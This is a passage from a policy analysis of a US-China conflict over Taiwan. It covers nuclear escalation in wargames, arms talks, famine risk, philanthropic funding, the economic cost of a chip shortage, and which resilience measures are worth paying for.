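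The American first strike resulted from a misjudgment. By the end of the first week, the United States and Japan had typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships, and two American teams wrongly concluded that they were losing the war. One accepted a Chinese enclave, while the other fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces, which would probably have killed at least 10 million people immediately. China still had enough missiles to cause several million American casualties.

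American conventional strikes on the mainland, a feared trigger for escalation, never led a China team to seriously consider nuclear use, even when the strikes destroyed nuclear missiles. America's larger arsenal didn't deter the China teams. Matthew Cancian, who helped run the games, writes in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) that the teams that struck first knew the United States could devastate their country, and that it made no difference to them whether it would do so with 300 warheads or 1,000.

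Fear of escalation and reluctance to break the nuclear taboo kept some teams from using nuclear weapons. An acceptable way out also helped. In five games China agreed to withdraw its troops in stages and got its prisoners back, so its leaders could claim that they had only meant to punish Taiwan and had succeeded.

### What the games can and can't show

Nuclear strikes occurred in eight of 15 games, but this does not mean that a real war would have a 53% chance of turning nuclear. The organizers approved every request to use nuclear weapons and told players to consider military usefulness and leave moral and political objections to their superiors. Only about a quarter of the China team members were experts on China. The combat rules also tended to give China early success followed by defeat, the situation that produced most of the requests.

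If real leaders granted one in ten requests to use nuclear weapons, nuclear strikes would have occurred in about 5% of the same games. McGuire also assumes 5% for a war the United States joins, but the match is a coincidence because nobody knows how often a Chinese or American leader would agree.

The games are better evidence about why commanders might ask for a nuclear strike, although the reasons differed in other games. CNAS's *Dangerous Straits* (2022) describes a single game set in 2027, run by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the television program *Meet the Press*. Neither side felt it had lost, but each crossed the other's red lines, and the game ended with China detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude near Hawaii. CNAS (2023) describes two more exercises, in which both China teams made nuclear threats at the start to keep the United States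 out. One of them later struck Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon because American forces had attacked the mainland.

The 15 CSIS and MIT games are stronger evidence than one strike on Guam, but they may understate the danger of attacks on the mainland. Their China teams could see on a status board how many missiles they had left, but real commanders with broken radars and communications might believe they were about to lose everything. SIPRI also warns that leaders in authoritarian systems may not get accurate information in a nuclear crisis.

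### Talking, limiting targets and backing down

In the CSIS and MIT games, each team could send its enemy a note with ceasefire terms at the end of every turn. Real governments may not have such a reliable channel. China canceled several military dialogues with the United States after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline is of little use unless both sides answer it, so the two governments would have to make a habit of answering before a crisis. They would also have to set up backup links that could survive attacks on satellites and cables. Private groups can help by arranging regular meetings between retired officers and scholars, who might be able to pass messages when officials aren't speaking.

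The most useful limit on targets would protect cities. All three games in which an American team answered a Chinese strike by hitting cities, or military sites inside them, ended in an all-out exchange. Two of those American teams thought they were attacking military targets, but this made no difference because the strikes still killed huge numbers of civilians. The United States could adopt this limit without China's agreement. It would have to do so in peacetime, when planners choose targets and assign weapons to them, because a president under attack has no time to order a new plan.

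Limits on conventional strikes are harder to justify. A rule against bombing the mainland would protect the ports that supply the invasion, and the CSIS and MIT team advises the United States against it. A narrower rule against attacking warning satellites and nuclear command centers would sacrifice less military advantage. Both sides would have to understand it before a war, and they currently disagree about the satellites.

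Washington and Taipei also need to decide before a war which concessions they could offer to end it with Taiwan still governing itself. Armistice talks in the Korean War took nearly two years, but in the games China reached its crisis within five weeks. Washington and Taipei have probably done too little of this planning. CGSR's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), a workshop report, finds that American thinking about victory relies heavily on escalation without explaining how to manage it.

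An easy way out could weaken deterrence by making an invasion less risky for Beijing, but this depends on the terms. Letting China withdraw and get its prisoners back would hardly encourage an invasion, because China would still have lost the war. An enclave, however, would be a gain, and China teams won an enclave in three of the seven games in which they struck first. If Beijing expected the United States to accept an enclave after a nuclear strike, it would have a reason to strike. The United States should therefore make its best offer before any nuclear use and never improve it afterwards.

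American leaders also need to be ready for heavy losses. If presidents and commanders had already played through the first week of such a war in an exercise, they would be less likely to panic as two American teams did. These exercises are one of the cheapest measures available.

### Arms talks in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His administration wants a treaty that includes China, but no negotiations had begun by December.

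On November 19, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no limits on weapons and no next steps. But Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. A day later, Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026) reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister saw no grounds yet to speak of renewed arms control talks.

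China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China refused to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026 officials from the two countries have talked quietly about China's growing arsenal and an American allegation that China carried out a small nuclear test in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

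Arms talks have to begin before a crisis, since tension over Taiwan led China to break them off. A cap on warheads would probably not stop a losing side from using the ones it had, because the number of weapons hardly affected wargame players' decisions. Talks would do more good by helping each government understand how the other would interpret its threats. They could also slow an arms race. The Arms Control Association proposes that the five long-established nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces. Beijing might refuse, because a freeze would leave it far behind the United States.

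The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* supports the opposite policy. Its exercise introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into a war set in 2030, and the paper concluded that the United States would be short of nuclear weapons for use in the region. On this view, restraint leaves a president with too few options and makes a Chinese strike more tempting.

The CSIS and MIT games give little support to a large expansion of the American nuclear arsenal. No American team asked for more or different nuclear weapons, and the most successful response to a Chinese strike needed only eight warheads. Matthew Cancian adds that a larger arsenal would take money from the conventional forces that might deter an invasion, and could tempt a president to strike first. But the successful response happened in just one game, and it required weapons suited to a limited attack, so the evidence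 doesn't show that the United States could safely give up its smaller weapons.

### Food after a nuclear war

Smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cut harvests for years, even in countries far from the fighting. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would get that high, so estimates of the resulting famine vary widely. In the worst cases, hunger would kill far more people than the explosions.

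Governments could plan how to share grain and redirect animal feed to people. Researchers could test crops that tolerate cold and foods that need little sunlight. World grain stocks normally last only a few months, so most of this work has to be finished before a war. Factories could expand production afterwards if someone had already shown that the methods work.

This measure has some advantages over the others. It doesn't require US or Chinese cooperation, and it would also help after a huge volcanic eruption. It is unlikely to weaken deterrence, because the prospect of more food for survivors would not make a government more willing to start a nuclear war.

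### Can private money make a difference?

The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field and ended its grants by 2023. Estimates from the early 2020s put philanthropic spending on nuclear issues at roughly $30 million to $50 million a year. Founders Pledge estimates that at most a thirtieth of this goes to work that would take effect after a first strike, which would be less than $2 million. In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office expected American nuclear forces to cost $756 billion over ten years, at least 1,500 times as much per year as donors were spending.

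Governments also pay for some research on reducing the risk. The Department of Defense funded the CSIS and MIT games, and family foundations gave some support to MIT's war-gaming lab, according to Cancian and Heginbotham's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*. Private donors can do more good by funding work that officials can't or won't pay for, such as unofficial meetings with Chinese experts, independent criticism of war plans and research on food.

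The strongest reason for doubt is that foundations have little influence over decisions that a few leaders make in secret, such as whether Xi answers the telephone or which targets an American president chooses. But foundations have sometimes changed policy by having ideas ready at the right time. The Carnegie Corporation funded research and meetings that helped produce the Nunn–Lugar program of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons.

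Even a very small reduction in the risk of nuclear war could be worth paying for. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a conflict before transformative AI, as in the middle case, and a 2.5% chance that the conflict leads to nuclear war, which is McGuire's figure for an invasion. If a $10 million program lowered that 2.5% to 2.475%, it would have a one in 20,000 chance of preventing a nuclear war. If such a war would kill 100 million people, the program would save an expected 5,000 lives at $2,000 each. That is at least as good as the best health charities, which save a life for a few thousand dollars. But nobody could measure an effect this small, and if the true reduction were a tenth as large, the cost would be $20,000 a life.

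Donors should therefore be wary of general disarmament campaigns and prefer projects with a clear way to influence a decision. For example, a group that helps officials draft settlement terms can at least find out whether anyone in government reads them.

### How much of the gain comes from delay?

Most of the added nuclear risk comes from the danger of the conflict itself rather than from delayed AI. On the same figures, a conflict adds 0.5 percentage points of risk. If the risk of nuclear war from all other causes is 0.5% a year and transformative AI would end it, a long chip outage that delayed AI by a year and a half would add 0.75 points. A long outage has a 10% chance in the middle case, so the delay would add about 0.08 points on average. The conflict itself would account for almost 90% of the total.

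Other reasonable assumptions make the delay more important. If most conflicts were blockades, with half the chance of nuclear war, and if the ordinary risk were 1% a year and the delay lasted two years, the delay would account for about 56% of the danger. But this assumes that transformative AI would end the nuclear threat. If governments kept their weapons, or if AI helped them find enemy submarines and made a first strike more tempting, a delay would add little to the value of nuclear work and could reduce it.

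### Would the risk fall after a war?

The Cuban missile crisis is the most hopeful precedent. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But both countries went on building weapons, and the world's stockpile kept growing until the 1980s.

A war over Taiwan could leave behind a more dangerous situation. A third of the CSIS and MIT games ended with a Chinese enclave on Taiwan, and in one of those the United States formed an alliance with Taiwan and stationed troops there permanently. Soldiers of two nuclear powers would then face each other on the same island. If China withdrew instead, it might rebuild its forces and try again. Other countries in the region might want their own nuclear weapons.

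The years after a war could therefore be more dangerous than the war itself. If the conflict doubled the ordinary risk from 0.5% to 1% a year, and transformative AI came eight years later, the extra risk would total about 4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 during the war. Each year of AI delay would add another point. If the shock instead led to agreements that halved the ordinary risk, the total risk over the same eight years would fall by about 2 points.

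That difference is a good reason to keep some nuclear experts and funding in reserve for the aftermath. The best time to agree on limits might be soon after a ceasefire, while leaders are still frightened, and negotiators would be more likely to succeed if they already had a draft.

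## Economic resilience

Economic resilience is the ability to keep making and supplying essential goods when an important source fails. A conflict over Taiwan would make it more valuable immediately, because factories around the world would run short of chips whether or not AI was delayed. The size of the increase depends on how much damage the shortage would do and how much of it people could prevent by preparing.

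### How Bloomberg Economics estimated the damage

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost 9.6% of world GDP in the first year, or about $10.6 trillion. It estimated that a blockade without a war would cost 5.3%.

Losing Taiwan's output would remove 62% of the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of the supply of older ones. Bloomberg's analysts assume that in a war China would also stop exporting chips, which would remove another 32% of older-chip capacity.

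They then assume that factories cut their output by the same percentage as their chip supply. Supply-chain experts call a chip a "golden screw", a part without which nobody can finish the product. In a blockade, output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. In a war, output outside China falls by 75% and 65% respectively. Output from Chinese factories falls by only 30%, because China keeps its own chips. Tables of what each industry buys from the others give the knock-on effects, such as lower sales of metal to carmakers.

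The analysts also model trade shocks. In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops, America's allies and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and ports in East Asia lose capacity. In the blockade scenario, the United States and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and the allies and China put 25% tariffs on each other's. For each industry, the analysts count only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock, to avoid counting the same lost output twice.

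The last step is a financial shock, which the analysts model as a jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. For a war, they model a jump about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

| First-year loss of GDP | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

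South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP in a war because it depends on the electronics trade and its ports are close to the fighting. The analysts assumed Taiwan's 40% loss based on other modern wars rather than calculating it with the model.

Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of world output. If their output fell by 30 to 60%, the direct loss would be 1.6 to 3.2% of world GDP. The total loss in a blockade is, by coincidence, also 5.3% of world GDP, so at least two percentage points of that loss must come from knock-on effects, tariffs and financial markets. These are harder to predict than the number of missing chips.

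The estimates also change quickly. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reported newer Bloomberg figures in June, which put the world loss in a war at "more than 8 percent" and Germany's at 14%, roughly twice that of the United States or China. That implies a loss of around 7% for China, down from an estimated 11% four months earlier, so the estimates are not precise to a decimal place.

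### A lower estimate for a blockade

In 2023, the Institute for Economics and Peace put the cost of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world GDP. Vision of Humanity's *Assessing the global economic ramifications of a Chinese blockade on Taiwan* calls the figure conservative. China would lose about 7% of its GDP and Taiwan almost 40%.

These two countries would bear $1.6 trillion of the loss, leaving $1.1 trillion for everyone else, or about 1.4% of their combined GDP. Bloomberg's figures imply that the rest of the world would lose roughly $4 trillion, or 4.5%. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the losses of countries outside the dispute. This is probably because Bloomberg assumes that every missing chip stops production, wherever the factory is, and because it adds tariffs between China and America's allies.

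Another figure that people quote, "well over two trillion dollars", comes from Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*. It is the total economic activity at risk in a blockade, rather than a measure of GDP. The largest item is $1.6 trillion of revenue at companies that use Taiwanese chips. This is more than those companies add to GDP, because much of the revenue from a phone, for example, pays for parts that other companies made.

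Closed sea lanes would probably cause only a small part of the damage from a conflict over Taiwan. Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, modeled the simultaneous closure of the Strait of Malacca, the Korea Strait and the waters between Taiwan and the Philippines. World GDP fell by only about 0.4% in the model, compared with 2.8% when the Strait of Hormuz closed. Ships can sail around the East Asian passages but not around Hormuz. The model leaves out goods bound for consumers and assumes that chips still leave Taiwan by air, so its estimate doesn't cover the full cost of a blockade. Still, the result suggests that the loss of chips would do more harm than the longer voyages.

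### Can factories manage without the missing chips?

Bloomberg's results depend heavily on the assumption that output falls in line with chip supply. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, nothing can replace the missing input. Suppose chips make up a share α of a factory's input costs, a share θ of its usual chips still arrives, and it has plenty of everything else. A standard formula, which Veetil and Vemmarath also use, then gives the share of normal output that the factory can keep:

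Output = [α·θ^ρ + (1 − α)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With chips at 5% of input costs, the losses are as follows.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output lost if 30% of chips are missing | Output lost if 60% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bloomberg's assumption) | 30% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 7% |

Even a slight ability to substitute for missing chips makes a moderate shortage much less harmful, but it helps far less in a severe one. Bloomberg's estimate that a blockade would cut car production by 30% is therefore probably too high, while its estimates for a war could be close to correct.

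Evidence on the elasticity is mixed. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) cites an estimate that companies could hardly replace imported inputs with domestic ones after Japan's 2011 earthquake. This supports Bloomberg's assumption for the first months.

Germany's economy withstood the loss of Russian gas better than some studies had predicted. Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia in early 2022, and studies paid for by industry groups and unions predicted that losing it would cut GDP by 6 to 12%. Another group of economists forecast a loss of only 1 to 3%, according to Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023). Russia stopped the main pipeline in August 2022. German gas use fell by 20%, but GDP grew by 2% that year and shrank only slightly over the winter. The government paid households and businesses lump sums based on their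 past gas use, which helped them afford their bills but still gave them a reason to save gas. Three of those economists think the lesson applies to China and Taiwan.

The lesson applies only partly to chips. Germany could replace Russian gas with gas from Norway or Texas, which burns the same way and could come in through its neighbors' terminals. But a carmaker can't put another company's chip in a brake controller without redesigning and testing the controller. It can do this within months for some chips, so assuming an elasticity near zero is reasonable at first but too pessimistic by the end of a year.

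### What carmakers did in 2021

The 2021 chip shortage is the best real test of how companies adapt. Demand for electronics had jumped during the pandemic, while fires, winter storms and COVID-19 closures interrupted supply. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), which drew on answers from more than 150 companies, buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five. Most of the scarce chips were old types, such as microcontrollers made with 40 to 250 nm processes and chips that manage power or read sensors.

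Walsh's *How auto companies are adapting to the global chip shortage* describes how carmakers bought whatever chips they could find and refitted their machines to handle them. They also considered rewriting software so that one chip could do more work. They shipped some cars without USB ports or hands-free driving, and Ford closed some plants so it could keep making trucks, which earn more.

Carmakers built 11 million fewer vehicles and lost more than $200 billion. American output fell from an average of 11.2 million vehicles a year before the pandemic to just under nine million in 2021, according to the Chicago Fed. It didn't return to 2019 levels until August 2022, almost two years after supply problems began. Fortune (2022) reported that new cars and trucks cost 11.8% more in December 2021 than a year earlier.

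The 2021 chip shortage did modest damage to whole economies. CBS News' *Chip shortage cost U.S. economy billions in 2021* gives an estimate of $240 billion for the United States, about 1% of GDP. The consultancy GlobalData cut its growth forecasts by 0.45 percentage points for the United States and 0.14 for Germany, according to F&I and Showroom.

Those losses came in a year when the world's fabs were running at over 90% of capacity and most chips still arrived. A blockade would remove about a third of older chips, and a war about two-thirds. Fabs elsewhere would have little spare capacity to fill the gap. Carmakers' workarounds would help with the first part of such a shortage, but rewriting software can't replace a missing airbag controller.

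### Duration, minerals and AI shares

Bloomberg's analysts model both scenarios as lasting a year, mainly for simplicity. They think a war might last a few months and a blockade would be broken or lifted much sooner than a year. But a three-month blockade could cost more than a quarter of the yearly figure, because factories would use up their chips within weeks and Taiwan's fabs might need months to restart. If a war wrecked the fabs, the losses would continue for years, and a first-year figure would omit most of them.

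The model also leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and magnets. Akimitsu measures this danger with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when there is only one supplier. American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Gallium production scores about 9,800 and rare-earth processing 8,100, and China dominates both. The ores are much more widely spread, so other countries could end China's dominance by building refineries, but they would have to finish them before a war.

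A crash in AI shares could add to the loss. TSMC's ten largest customers are worth $14 trillion, and Americans own most of their shares. If the shares lost half their value and American shareholders cut their spending by three cents for each dollar they lost, spending would fall by at most $210 billion, or about 0.7% of US GDP. Bloomberg's financial shock already covers part of this, but companies would also cancel investments.

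A reasonable estimate is that a year-long blockade of Taiwan would reduce world GDP by 2 to 5%, and a war between the United States and China would reduce it by 5 to 10%. Even the low end of either range would mean a worldwide recession.

The losses within that range would depend on who got the remaining chips. European officials once played out a crisis in which Taiwan's chip exports fell by half, and they expected their economies to cope. According to Leonard, the delegates playing Taipei and Washington then told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips because Taiwan relies on US military support.

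### Harm in poorer countries

Poor countries buy few advanced chips, but many of them sell raw materials to China or owe it money. In *Second Order Impacts of Aggression Toward Taiwan*, Beardsley, Park and Wei (2024) studied these links for Duke University, using statistics on how the GDP of 131 countries moved together from 2002 to 2022. In their main scenario, a blockade and sanctions cut GDP by 10% in Taiwan, 2% in China, and 1% in the G7 countries, South Korea and Australia.

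GDP then fell most in small European economies such as Moldova and Albania, by 4.5 to 9%. It fell by 1 to 6% in the worst-hit countries of southern and central Africa, including the oil exporters Gabon and Angola, and by 1 to 3.5% in much of Asia. Mongolia's economy was still shrinking three years later.

A 9% loss from a 1 or 2% shock in the large economies seems too high. The statistics come from a period in which China's economy never shrank, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if it did. But Bloomberg expects China to lose 8.9% in a blockade, more than four times what Beardsley and colleagues assumed. The Beardsley results are a better guide to which countries are exposed than to how much they would lose.

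Debt could spread the crisis quickly. Rhodium Group expects China to pause new overseas investment, loans and aid, worth about $100 billion a year. Sri Lanka, Pakistan and Laos, which have relied on China to renew old loans, would suffer most. Banks would also cut trade finance, the short-term credit that covers goods in transit and supports up to a third of world trade. A country that could afford wheat might then find no bank willing to guarantee the payment.

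Fuel prices could rise or fall. Fighting near shipping routes would push them up, but China and Taiwan would buy less oil and gas, which would push them down. Countries that import fuel might gain overall, while exporters such as Angola would lose income.

The evidence on food is thin. A consultancy cited by Taipei Times (2024) expects Chinese fertilizer exports to stop, which would raise prices and could shrink harvests a season later. Nobody seems to have estimated how many people would go hungry. Beardsley and colleagues tried to model undernourishment and foreign aid, but the results were too uncertain to use.

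Leonard reports that the world would face acute shortages of pacemakers and insulin pumps. These devices need few chips, so their makers could outbid carmakers if suitable chips existed anywhere. China also makes many ingredients in common drugs, and a war that cut them off could harm far more patients than a shortage of pacemakers. There is no good estimate of that harm either.

### Which preparations are worth paying for?

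Companies and governments already spend heavily on some kinds of resilience, so a private funder can add the most by supporting work that no company would profit from and no government considers its responsibility.

| Measure | Who mainly pays now | What a private funder could add |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles of chips and parts | Manufacturers, for their own use | A survey of the chips that essential devices need; small reserves for hospitals |
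| Taiwan's fuel reserves | Taiwan's state energy companies, and so its customers and taxpayers | Exercises and rationing plans |
| Shipping and war-risk insurance | Shipowners, with governments as a last resort | Draft rules for a shared government scheme |
| Backup supplies of older chips | Chipmakers, their customers and public subsidies | Tested designs that accept chips from several makers |
| Emergency aid for poor countries | Donor governments, development banks and UN agencies | Money in reserve, payment systems and debt clauses |

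Stockpiling suits older chips, because a car or medical device uses the same ones for years. Carmakers use 5 to 10% of the world's chips. If they also account for 5 to 10% of the $574 billion in yearly chip sales, a three-month supply would cost them $7 billion to $14 billion. Holding it would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion a year, assuming interest and storage come to 10% of its value. That would be worth paying if the stockpile had even a 1% chance each year of preventing a loss like the one in 2021. Carmakers can afford this themselves. Buyers would have to build their stocks in calm times, because a rush to hoard would itself cause a shortage.

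Stockpiling AI chips makes less sense, because newer chips soon make them outdated and a company that owns them earns more by using them than by storing them.

Storing more fuel in Taiwan could protect the world economy more than any other measure here. Coal is a cheaper way to gain time than gas because it is easier to store. At $120 a tonne, an extra month's supply would cost roughly $400 million. The power company could burn the oldest coal and replace it, so the yearly cost would be only interest and storage, which might come to $40 million. On Bloomberg's figures, each month of a blockade would cost the world about $490 billion. Coal that prevented a tenth of one month's loss would be worth buying even if the chance of a blockade were one in a thousand each year. Taiwan would also have to keep enough coal plants in working order.

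The extra fuel would be useful even if no chips could leave the island. Fabs that keep running don't have to be restarted, and the chips they make can leave as soon as the blockade ends. But fabs also need imported chemicals, so Taiwan would have to store those too.

In the "Energy Siege" exercise, players suggested larger gas tanks and agreements to divert tankers in a crisis and to share gas with partners such as Japan. Singleton and colleagues also report a proposal to station staff at key electrical substations to take manual control after a cyberattack. Sharing agreements and trained staff cost far less than tanks, and a foundation could pay for the exercises that test them.

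Shipping insurance has to be ready early, because insurers can withdraw cover within days and, according to CSIS's *Scared Strait*, many of the economic effects would probably appear before any fighting. In 2023 Ukraine worked with London insurers on a scheme that made cover cheaper for ships using its Black Sea ports. A similar scheme could keep tankers coming to Taiwan during a quarantine, or keep ships sailing to Japan and South Korea during a blockade. It would do little for Taiwan in a submarine war, because compensation can't replace a lost crew. Only governments could cover the losses, since one gas tanker costs around $250 million.

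Backup supplies of older chips matter most in a war, which would cut off supplies from both Taiwan and China. These chips sell for little, so few companies will build a fab and leave half its capacity unused in case of a crisis. Governments can pay for spare capacity, but it is cheaper to design products that work with more than one supplier's chips. A manufacturer that has already tested a second supplier's part can switch in weeks. Carmakers would lose enough in a shortage to do this testing themselves. Makers of cheap ventilators or water pumps for poor countries may not, and a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars could pay for the tests.

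Emergency aid is the best opportunity for private donors. A war would cut the budgets of the governments that usually pay for aid just as more people needed it. Donors can't replace $100 billion a year of Chinese lending, but they could get cash to the poorest households quickly if they had already chosen the countries and tested the payment systems. They could also pay lawyers to write loan clauses that suspend repayments during a major war. Some loans to Caribbean countries already have similar clauses that apply after hurricanes.

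### Would resilience make war more likely?

If a war would ruin everyone, leaders have a strong reason to avoid it. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan* presents this as the only reassuring part of Bloomberg's earlier estimate. Making the war less ruinous could therefore make it more likely.

Beijing would decide whether to attack, so China's own losses matter most for deterrence. IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026) reports that nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the strait, including 58% of the country's seaborne imports. China's own stockpiles would reduce the loss if that trade stopped, which makes them a more worrying sign than stockpiles elsewhere, such as the chips held by American carmakers.

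Storing more fuel in Taiwan should make a blockade less likely, because China would have to keep it up for longer and risk more to get the same concessions. Stockpiles in America and Europe have a less certain effect. They should help deter Beijing by making it easier for governments to impose and maintain sanctions on China, but they could also give those governments less reason to care what happens to Taiwan. The deterrent effect is probably larger in Europe, where fear of economic damage is a main obstacle to sanctions. Aid for poor countries would hardly affect Beijing's decision.

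### Would chip resilience shorten the AI delay?

Some people would welcome a delay because they fear that companies will build AI they can't control, or that AI will take over jobs faster than societies can adapt. They want more time for safety research and laws. Others think a delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, six million more people would die for each year of delay. Some also fear that a chip shortage would help China catch up.

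Most resilience measures don't affect this dispute. Older chips, insulin pumps, fertilizer and debt relief have almost no influence on when transformative AI arrives. Taiwan's fuel reserves and the advanced fabs and packaging plants abroad do affect that timing.

The fuel has only a small effect on AI progress. In the basic case, a one-year outage sets AI back by about 0.4 years, so shortening an outage by a month would save about 12 days. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could still object. If each year of delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, 12 days would lower it by about 0.03 points. With eight billion people alive, that would mean more than two million fewer expected deaths, and on those assumptions the delay could be worth more than the economic loss.

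That objection assumes that a delay caused by a blockade would be as useful as a peaceful one. But if Taiwan ran out of fuel, it could be pushed into a settlement, or the United States could be pushed into a war, and either would damage cooperation on AI safety. People who want AI to slow down can support backup supplies of older chips and aid for poor countries without shortening the delay.
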